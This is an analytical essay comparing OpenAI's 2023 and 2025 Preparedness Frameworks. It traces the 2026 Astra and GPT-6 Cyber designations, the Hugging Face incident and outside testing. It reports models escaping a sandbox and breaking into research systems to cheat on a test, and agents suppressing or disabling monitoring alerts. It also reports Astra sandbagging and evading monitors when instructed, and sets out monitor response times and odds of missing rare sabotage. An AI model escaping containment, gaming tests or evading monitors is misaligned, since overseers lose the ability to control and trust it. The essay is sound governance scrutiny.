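| Threats the safeguards must cover | Those that raise the score, plus unprompted Critical-level tasks | Malicious people inside or outside OpenAI, and a misaligned model | Tightened |

The 2025 framework improves most on the limit on remaining risk. The 2023 limit, post-mitigation High, was loose. In biology, it would have let OpenAI keep training a model that, even with its safeguards on, could help someone with basic training create a weapon. The 2025 standard requires the company to consider how severe harm could come about while the model is in its laboratories and to protect against each route. Like the release rule, it is weakened by the fact that only OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

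The halt has no exemption for safety work, which makes it stricter than OpenAI probably intended. Researchers often make a model safer by training it further, so the halt would stop some of the work that produces the safeguards.

#### Alignment, or a strong enough cage

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI lists five arguments that it could use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
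- Its values hold up in unfamiliar situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out.
- People and other AI systems would catch it in time.
- Restrictions on the system around it prevent the harm.

For each route to harm, one of these arguments can be enough. OpenAI could therefore keep training a Critical model it suspected of being misaligned, if it trusted its monitors and sealed computers to contain the model.

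There is a good case for allowing this, because nobody has an agreed method for proving that a model is aligned, and a company required to produce dependable evidence might be tempted to overstate weak evidence. Several independent barriers may protect people better than one confident judgement that a model is aligned.

A safety case that depends on containment is weakest for cybersecurity, because the dangerous ability is breaking through barriers. OpenAI acknowledged in its threshold table that a model able to get past sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment) or monitoring could compromise its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Cybersecurity is also the only area in which OpenAI has so far announced a Critical model.

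None of the twelve items in the change log mentions the old development ceiling, the exemption for safety work or the evidence of alignment.

### An unwritten standard

Appendix C of the 2025 framework gives example safeguards for High models and lists the security practices they require. The framework has no equivalent for Critical models, so if a model reaches that level, the halt lasts until OpenAI meets a standard that it hasn't yet written.

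The requirement that controls be "specified" is also easy to meet, because a company only has to write down what the controls must be, which could be done quickly. OpenAI still has to put the safeguards in place under its separate duty to minimize risk during development, but that duty doesn't include the word "halt".

The framework also lacks a procedure for deciding that development may resume. OpenAI designed its review process, including the Safeguards Report and SAG's listed options, for deployments. Presumably OpenAI Leadership would decide after taking advice from SAG, but OpenAI hasn't committed to a report, a recommendation or a public notice before it resumes training.

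Under the 2023 framework, an outsider who learned the safeguarded model's capabilities could at least have compared them with OpenAI's published description of High. The 2025 framework gives outsiders no standard for judging Critical safeguards, and it doesn't require OpenAI to publish one.

The marginal risk clause covers systems a rival has developed, whether or not the rival has released them, and it isn't limited to OpenAI's safeguards at release. A rival's carelessness while developing a system could therefore be grounds for OpenAI to relax its own protections during development, subject to the clause's three conditions. The 2023 development rule had no such exception.

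### Astra

These provisions had their first test in the summer of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
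| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 5 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, a second Critical model, to selected customers |

OpenAI first gave public notice in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts. It said it was pausing "internal activities involving Astra" that didn't yet meet its strengthened security requirements, while work that met them could continue.

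OpenAI then spent just over three weeks gathering evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the material in training. Its researchers therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

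OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its ability to find exploits, which would not have met the more demanding 2023 clause on exploits. Astra could still have been Critical under the 2023 framework's other clause, which covers a model that devises and carries out new attacks from a general goal. OpenAI kept that clause unchanged but didn't say in its announcement whether Astra meets it. If Astra doesn't, OpenAI could have continued training it as a High model under the old framework, and the development rule applies to Astra more because OpenAI widened the Critical threshold in 2025 than because it changed the rule.

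### Did OpenAI halt?

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI's own account describes less than a full halt.

OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, of its latest models intended for deployment. It was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Some Astra training already met the new security requirements and was continuing, but a "significant number" of other workloads remained paused. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams couldn't proceed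 until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

The two-week pause may not have been a response to the Critical finding. If it had ended by 18 August, as OpenAI's use of the past tense suggests, it began by 4 August, two days before the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical. In its September post, OpenAI said the pause came after the Hugging Face breach and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article tied the pause to the framework's commitment to stop at Critical and said OpenAI had already determined that Astra was at that level, though on 18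 August the company was still saying only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI a defence. The halt applies to a model that reaches Critical, and Astra wasn't officially Critical until 1 September. For the preceding 25 days, the framework required additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI was adding. But OpenAI doesn't usually wait for certainty. It treated ChatGPT agent as High because it couldn't rule out that the model was High, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as done "out of an abundance of caution". Had OpenAI taken the same approach to the halt, it would have stopped all further development of Astra on 7 August until a Critical standard existed.

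OpenAI could also claim to have met the condition immediately, because its announcement that day listed new controls. If the list specified a Critical standard, the halt began and ended with that announcement, which the 2025 wording doesn't rule out.

In August, OpenAI put large runs on hold but continued smaller ones, partly to produce evidence about safety. This looks more like the 2023 rule than the halt OpenAI had promised. It was arguably more sensible than a complete stop, though OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

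It is also unclear whether stopping work on a Critical model means stopping work on its successor. The 2023 duty concerned "that model", while the 2025 table refers only to "further development". If the current model is Critical, a more capable successor almost certainly will be too. OpenAI did pause a training run for future versions of Astra, which it restarted on 28 August, whether or not it thought the framework required this.

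### Was there a Critical standard before work resumed?

By 28 August OpenAI had published a fair amount about its new controls. The list of 7 August included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. The post of 18 August gave more detail on monitoring:

- Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.
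- OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern.
- For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. On these targets, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of an attack and the pause, which is a long time when a model can find and exploit unknown flaws without help. The delay doesn't make the monitors useless, because they are meant to be one barrier among several.

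OpenAI didn't call any of this its Critical standard. It came closest to stating one on 1 September, four days after the large run had restarted, under a heading about the safeguards that critical capabilities require. It wrote that it must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to develop new exploits or attack well-protected targets, and that it must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. The second duty applies during development as well as after release.

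Those are reasonable aims, but OpenAI set no pass marks for them, so a reader can't tell what result would have kept the large run on hold longer. OpenAI said only that it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

OpenAI published many of its controls before the restart and the closest thing to a Critical standard afterwards. The framework requires the company to specify a standard but doesn't require it to publish one. OpenAI may therefore well have complied, but outsiders can't confirm this independently.

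#### The evidence that Astra was aligned

OpenAI did collect the kind of evidence the 2023 rule had required. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

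These results are impressive, but findings OpenAI published two days later make them harder to rely on. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

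OpenAI stressed that Astra did this when told to, and that it had seen no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. This is not evidence that Astra was faking its good behaviour. But the ability weakens both kinds of argument for continuing development, because a model that can hide underperformance is harder to judge from tests, and a model that can evade monitors is harder to contain.

In November, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" at the research stage, and that it therefore relies heavily on security and sandboxing. This limitation is a sound reason to build strong containment, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 condition. If OpenAI had kept that condition, it might have had to choose between breaking it and stopping work on any Critical model.

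#### Release, two days after the rating

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release, the same test it applies to a High model. The 2023 framework would have required a Critical model to come down two levels, to Medium, before release. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers provided a further safeguard, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

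### The update that was supposed to come first

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". That update would have been the natural place for a Critical standard. But OpenAI was still using the 2025 text when it designated Astra as Critical and released it, seven months after launching the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

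This breaks no commitment, because OpenAI had only said it expected to make the update. It still matters, because the update was meant to prepare OpenAI for Critical models. Readers in 2025 could reasonably have excused the missing standard because they expected OpenAI to fill it in before anyone needed it.

The revision OpenAI announced on 18 August is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, in an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios reported that the changes include introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI also said it intended to involve outside organisations.

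As far as OpenAI's public posts and press coverage show, it had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't fill the gap. It repeats the wording of the Critical cyber threshold as its own Tier 3 but doesn't require development to halt. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it applies the document mainly to models already deployed externally.

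### GPT-6 Cyber

The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI released the second Critical model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws so that defenders can fix them first. Researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

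The 2025 framework halts development only "until" OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. If OpenAI specified one for Astra, it had already met that condition for cybersecurity, so GPT-6 Cyber didn't have to wait. The halt therefore seems to apply only once per category, although every model still needs adequate safeguards during development. Under the 2023 rule, each new model needed its own score of High or below.

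Astra's safeguards also don't suit GPT-6 Cyber well, because much of Astra's protection comes from refusing requests. In tests that involved breaking into remote systems, Astra refused every task, even in its version for security professionals, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI relies instead on choosing its customers and watching what the model does. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists continuous monitoring for misalignment, limits that keep high-risk tools to approved internet addresses, and special oversight for critical infrastructure.

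ETV Bharat also reported that, without a special prompt, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its authorised targets in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. These tests come close to the question OpenAI set itself in 2023, whether a model would begin an attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI now publishes such results, but no rule sets how good they must be.

### Pauses and proposals since September

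The broadest stop followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's November post. The 2025 framework didn't require this. If OpenAI finds that safeguards aren't working, the framework requires it to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company has also built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This shortens the shutdown itself, but not the time staff need to notice a problem and decide to act.

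In the same post, OpenAI described three stages: research, internal use and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with SAG, which is weaker wording than the framework uses for releases. The post is the fullest public account of how OpenAI now controls development and could become the basis of a new framework, but it has no change log or amendment process.

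At the end of November OpenAI went further and proposed common rules for all leading developers. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that the company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. The first criterion would be that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI had found Astra's behaviour harder to monitor than Sol's.

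The proposal is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework and is not yet binding. Its timing is closer to the 2023 framework than to the 2025 one. In 2023, OpenAI committed to having safeguards ready by the time a model became Critical, whereas the halt it adopted in 2025 begins only after a model becomes Critical.

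## What protections apply to internal use and to the model's weights?

Models below Critical also need protection before release. OpenAI's staff may use them internally for months, sometimes as agents with access to the company's code and computers, and a thief could copy their weights at any time. The 2023 framework had a rule about weight theft but almost nothing about internal use. The 2025 framework has rules about both, but they leave OpenAI considerable discretion.

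### A new duty for models that staff use

The 2023 Preparedness Framework restricted external release and, for models rated Critical, further development, but not internal use. OpenAI could therefore let every employee use a model rated High in cybersecurity with no safeguards except protection against theft.

The 2025 framework closes part of this gap. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The danger is that an agent able to break through digital barriers, and pursuing aims of its own, could switch off the monitoring on which the company's other protections depend. The duty has tightened. Stein-Perlman, who disliked much of the new text, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this was "much better" than the single sentence on alignment in the old one. (The change log mentions new safeguard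 guidelines but not the fact that one of them covers internal use, so for once it omits an improvement.)

High ratings in the other two Tracked Categories don't trigger the duty. That is fairly easy to defend for biology, because a model acting alone can't do much with a pathogen without access to a laboratory. It is much harder to defend for self-improvement, because OpenAI defines that High threshold by the effect of giving every one of its researchers a capable assistant, which it would see mainly through large-scale internal use. The assistants would also help build the next models, so a misaligned one could plant flaws in its successors. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that a High self-improvement rating triggered the misalignment safeguards too.

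OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale" either. It could mean the number of employees who use the model, the number of agents running at once or the computing power they use. If ten researchers each ran 2,000 agents, the deployment would be small by the first measure and large by the second.

Other passages, read together, would require safeguards for a High internal agent in any category and at any scale. The framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally", and any covered system that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. The threshold table is narrower, and the framework has no rule for choosing between the table and these passages.

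### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The threshold table also leaves it unclear whether the duty applies to every High cyber model, which led to a public argument. OpenAI wrote in the table's risk column that a High cyber model could undermine its monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but the column of duties doesn't mention that capability. Long-range autonomy is the Research Category for models that can carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without anyone directing them. Stein-Perlman noticed in April 2025 that OpenAI might mean the duty to apply only to models with both abilities, but he couldn't tell from the text.

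In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other long computer tasks. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group The Midas Project, lists the release under "Evading the rules" and argues that the High classification should have triggered misalignment safeguards, which it says were missing. The group also alleged that OpenAI had breached California's frontier AI law.

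OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported that month. The company said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading is supported by the fact that the duty is unconditional. OpenAI's is supported by the fact that the risk it guards against is conditional, since it would be odd to require protection from a danger that can't arise. But the framework lists five arguments that OpenAI accepts as answers to misalignment, and one is that the model can't carry out the harmful task by itself. If GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, OpenAI could have met the duty by making that argument in a Safeguards Report, without claiming that the duty didn't apply.

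On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must show that a High cyber model is safe to use at scale, possibly by showing that it isn't autonomous. On OpenAI's reading, the company has no obligation until it finds that the model is autonomous. Because long-range autonomy has no threshold, OpenAI decides when a model counts as autonomous. OpenAI had been more cautious about the cyber rating, which it applied without proof that the model qualified.

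Cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, and such a model comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes more sense for a model that is High only because it can find and exploit individual flaws. The company clarified its reading in a system card without amending the framework, so the same question can come up with every High cyber model.

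### What would count as protection

In an appendix to the 2025 framework, OpenAI suggests tests that could support each of its five arguments about misalignment. To show that a model has good values, testers would put it in difficult situations and send it adversarial requests, and OpenAI would check the record of earlier deployments for failures. To show that it follows instructions, the company would point to heavy use or realistic tests in which the model consistently did what users wanted. To test monitoring, testers would train an agent to be as hostile as they liked, or pretend to be one, and measure how often the monitors caught it. To test containment, they would check whether the model could break a weaker copy of the real barriers.

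Stein-Perlman doesn't object to the argument from lack of autonomous ability, and he thinks monitoring and containment could be good grounds, although he expects OpenAI to test them badly. He is "very concerned" about the arguments from values and instructions. He thinks behavioural tests can't give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming (secretly working towards aims its developers would reject). A scheming model could behave well in every test and act harmfully only on rare occasions in real use.

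Testing can miss rare sabotage that would happen repeatedly in heavy internal use. Suppose a model would sabotage its monitors once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 2,000 tasks would have about a 98% chance of finding nothing, but staff who gave the model five million tasks a year should expect about 50 attempts. Sabotage would be even harder to catch if the model could tell a test from real work.

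His objection applies less to the hostile-agent test, because the testers make the agent hostile themselves and the result doesn't depend on the real model's honesty. But OpenAI gives this test, like the others, only as an example and doesn't commit to using it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, the models escaped from an environment that the company had tried to isolate. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

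OpenAI had deliberately turned off some protections for these tests, in line with the framework's rule that tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses. Monitoring doesn't reduce what a model can do in a test, but OpenAI didn't run its existing software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble on these tests. It already used that software on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents.

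The company admitted in August that it hadn't extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. Researchers later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimated that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In October, after another upgrade, it simulated the incident again and found that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the first escape, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. These estimates benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July.

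In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between agents, and some internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool had also raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

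#### Which duties the incident touched

The duty on internal misalignment is the most obviously relevant protection. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented it, and mentioned the earlier argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. The answer depends on the terms "large-scale" and "deployment", which OpenAI never defined. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the complaint in a Californian lawsuit, which is large-scale by most measures. But companies don't usually call a test a deployment.

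If tests fall outside the duty, the framework requires OpenAI to run the most dangerous versions of its models, those with their refusals removed, without requiring any misalignment safeguards while they run. If tests fall inside the duty, OpenAI fell short of the appendix's example for monitoring, which is evidence that people "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". The appendix's example for containment is testing of the barriers. OpenAI had tested and validated these, but the models got out through flaws that were unknown at the time.

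The incident was also relevant to the security practices for High models, which include limited privileges and constant log monitoring. On 18 August OpenAI reported that it had since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which suggests that its systems had previously granted more access than necessary.

A Critical rating would have brought stricter duties, because it requires safeguards during development, however "deployment" is defined. The research model found and used unknown flaws without human help, as the Critical cyber clause describes, but the clause also requires a model to do this across "many" well-protected critical systems. OpenAI evidently hadn't rated the model Critical, since in September it called Astra the first model it had designated at that level. In an update to its first public notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised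 to review the matter under the framework with SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

#### What OpenAI now requires

The August rules require monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The Tribune reported that by the end of October the monitoring also covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

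The best evidence that the monitoring works is a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Before July, OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks.

According to IT之家's summary of a November OpenAI post, once a model moves from research into internal use, staff can let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring, particularly to stop it from bypassing restrictions or sending data to unauthorised places.

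These requirements go further than the 2025 duty because they cover tests and training as well as everyday use, and don't depend on a finding of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI announced them in blog posts and hasn't added them to the framework. The separate *Frontier Governance Framework* gives them little formal basis. OpenAI applies it to internal use only "in some cases", and describes its risk levels for loss of control, except those on self-improvement, as exploratory. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the Midas Project alleges that the company never published these levels for GPT-5.6 or Astra, and OpenAI denies breaking the law.

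OpenAI has also not settled when internal use may resume after a problem. On 20 July, the day before it acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, the company disclosed that it had withdrawn a model built for long tasks from internal use after the model got round its sandbox. It had restored access some weeks later with new monitoring, which it checked by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. A post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, criticizes the company for making this decision without a formal standard. The criticism is fair, since the 2025 framework sets no test for resuming internal use, even for a High model.

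On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the "safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The 2025 duty was written to prevent this danger.

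OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims, which rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law, not on the framework.

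### Protecting the weights

Both frameworks require stronger security once a model is High, because a thief could run it without refusals or monitoring.

| Point | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Ready by the time a model reaches High | Controls apply to High models "as they are developed" | Vaguer |
| Force of the list | Measures that protection "might require" | Practices that OpenAI "will require" | Tightened |
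| Access | A limited list of named people, with strict approval | People whose jobs need it; further approval "may" apply | Vaguer |
| Where the model runs | Only in restricted environments | Isolated workloads, as one layer of defence among several | Vaguer |
| Day-to-day security | Higher priority for "information security controls" | Round-the-clock monitoring, patching, supplier checks, practice attacks | Tightened |
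| Who checks | OpenAI's security team | Regular third-party audits as well | Tightened |
| What the public learns | No provision | Periodic summaries of findings and fixes | Tightened |

The best part of the 2023 rule was its deadline. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach High in June, it had to finish hardening its security by June, because the company said such work needs "adequate lead time". The 2025 framework sets no such deadline. Its security controls apply during development, so on a strict reading they must be in place as soon as a model reaches High. But the framework also requires less testing during training, so OpenAI may not yet know that the model has reached High.

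The 2025 list is longer and more firmly worded, using "will require" where the 2023 list used "might". Some of the 2023 measures were more concrete, though. OpenAI suggested immediately limiting access to a set of named people and restricting access to "algorithmic secrets", the know-how behind its training methods. The 2025 list replaces these with general principles, such as giving staff only the access their jobs require. OpenAI hasn't dropped a promise, since the 2023 measures were only possibilities, but it is now less clear what the company would do. The appendix containing the 2025 list is also titled "Illustrative", which is hard to square with "will require".

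The third-party security audits are an improvement, because the 2023 framework promised outside audits of the capability tests and their mitigations but not of security. Now auditors must regularly validate OpenAI's security controls against "relevant standards", and the company must summarise the results publicly. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names two of the standards. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report is an independent examination of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

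Outsiders can check whether OpenAI holds such a certificate or report. Holding one is evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't establish that a foreign intelligence service couldn't steal the weights. Stein-Perlman judged it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". He wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expects to withstand, publish results of simulated break-ins and report its security incidents, which he complained it had declined to do in the past. He also suggested a stronger principle, that even staff should find it really hard to download the weights.

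OpenAI's later statements are more specific but still hard to test. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access to them, and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outward connections by default. In July, models got out despite the sandboxes. After the incident, OpenAI reported that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI added an extra layer of encryption or hadn't fully encrypted the weights before.

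OpenAI's August account of the incident doesn't describe any theft of weights. The company published a detailed technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent one. This is close to the incident reporting Stein-Perlman had asked for, which the 2025 security list doesn't require.

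## Who checks OpenAI's decisions, and what must it publish?

The 2025 framework requires only one kind of outside check, regular security audits. OpenAI decides whether outsiders examine its capability tests, its safeguards or its reasons for releasing a model. It must now publish more of its results than the 2023 framework required, but it no longer has to keep its board as well informed.

### From audits to optional tests

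In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its scorecard evaluations and the related safeguards. The auditors would either repeat the tests or review the method, to make sure OpenAI was reporting its results accurately. SAG would decide how often audits took place, with no minimum, and OpenAI Leadership could overrule SAG. In both scenarios at the end of the document, the audit goes ahead only if OpenAI can find qualified auditors. The wording did require some audits, but one every five years might have satisfied it.

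In 2025 OpenAI replaced the audits with three kinds of outside help, each with its own conditions:

| Outside help | When OpenAI uses it |
|---|---|
| Independent tests of a model's capabilities | If OpenAI thinks the release warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible" |
| Attacks on the safeguards | If OpenAI thinks the release warrants them and good testers are available |
| Expert opinions on the evidence before SAG | If SAG chooses to ask |

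OpenAI could go years without any of these kinds of outside help and still comply with the 2025 framework. Even a model that seems close to Critical doesn't automatically go to outside testers, because the Safety Advisory Group "retains discretion" over when to request deeper tests. OpenAI also dropped a 2023 promise to keep giving governments and outside researchers access to models around their release. The change log mentions neither loss.

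The new kinds of help can reveal flaws in a test that an audit would miss, though. Suppose OpenAI's biology test leaves out the laboratory step at which most attackers fail. An auditor who repeats the test will get the same score and confirm that OpenAI reported it correctly, but a biologist who can question the model freely might notice the missing step. The audits promised in 2023 were better at catching misreported results, so a strict policy would require both audits and independent testing.

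### Who tested the models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has continued to use outside testers since this became optional. It listed o3's outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside testing of its next few releases.

| Release | Outside testers | What they did |
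|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Tested early versions and the final candidates for launch, including for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI, SecureBio, a panel of biology experts | Attacked the safeguards and tested biological capability |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | METR and others | Reviewed OpenAI's method for malicious fine-tuning |
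| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Tested autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking |
| Astra, September 2026 | Government agencies and selected safety organisations, as OpenAI promised in August | Were to test the model's capabilities |

OpenAI let those of these testers who worked on cybersecurity and biology use GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning, which helped them look for sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, because a model may show signs of this only in its reasoning. The 2023 framework did not guarantee auditors this kind of access.

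The review of gpt-oss came closest to the kind of audit described in the 2023 framework. OpenAI said that few organisations outside the major developers have the computers and expertise to repeat such large experiments, so it asked outsiders to criticise its method instead. It changed the final experiments in response, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The 2023 framework had promised methodology reviews of this kind, but OpenAI had withdrawn that promise about four months before this review.

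The outside testing therefore looks better than one would expect from the 2025 wording. But most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the list includes only the tests it chose to arrange.

#### The testers' contracts

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers in November 2025. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their reports for accuracy and confidential material before the testers can publish them. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

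One contract excerpt treats everything a tester learns from an unreleased model as confidential and allows publication only with OpenAI's written approval. Another exempts results from the publicly released version, so a tester with that contract could repeat the work after launch and publish freely. This isn't possible for a model that OpenAI never releases, so if an outside laboratory found something alarming in one, the public would learn of it only if OpenAI agreed.

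There are good reasons for some of these terms. A report on biological capability could contain dangerous instructions, and a developer won't show its unreleased models to people who can describe them to a competitor. Several testers have published under this arrangement, including METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on the earlier model o1. But readers see only the approved reports, so they can't tell whether any others were withheld. Testers also need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back, whatever the payment terms.

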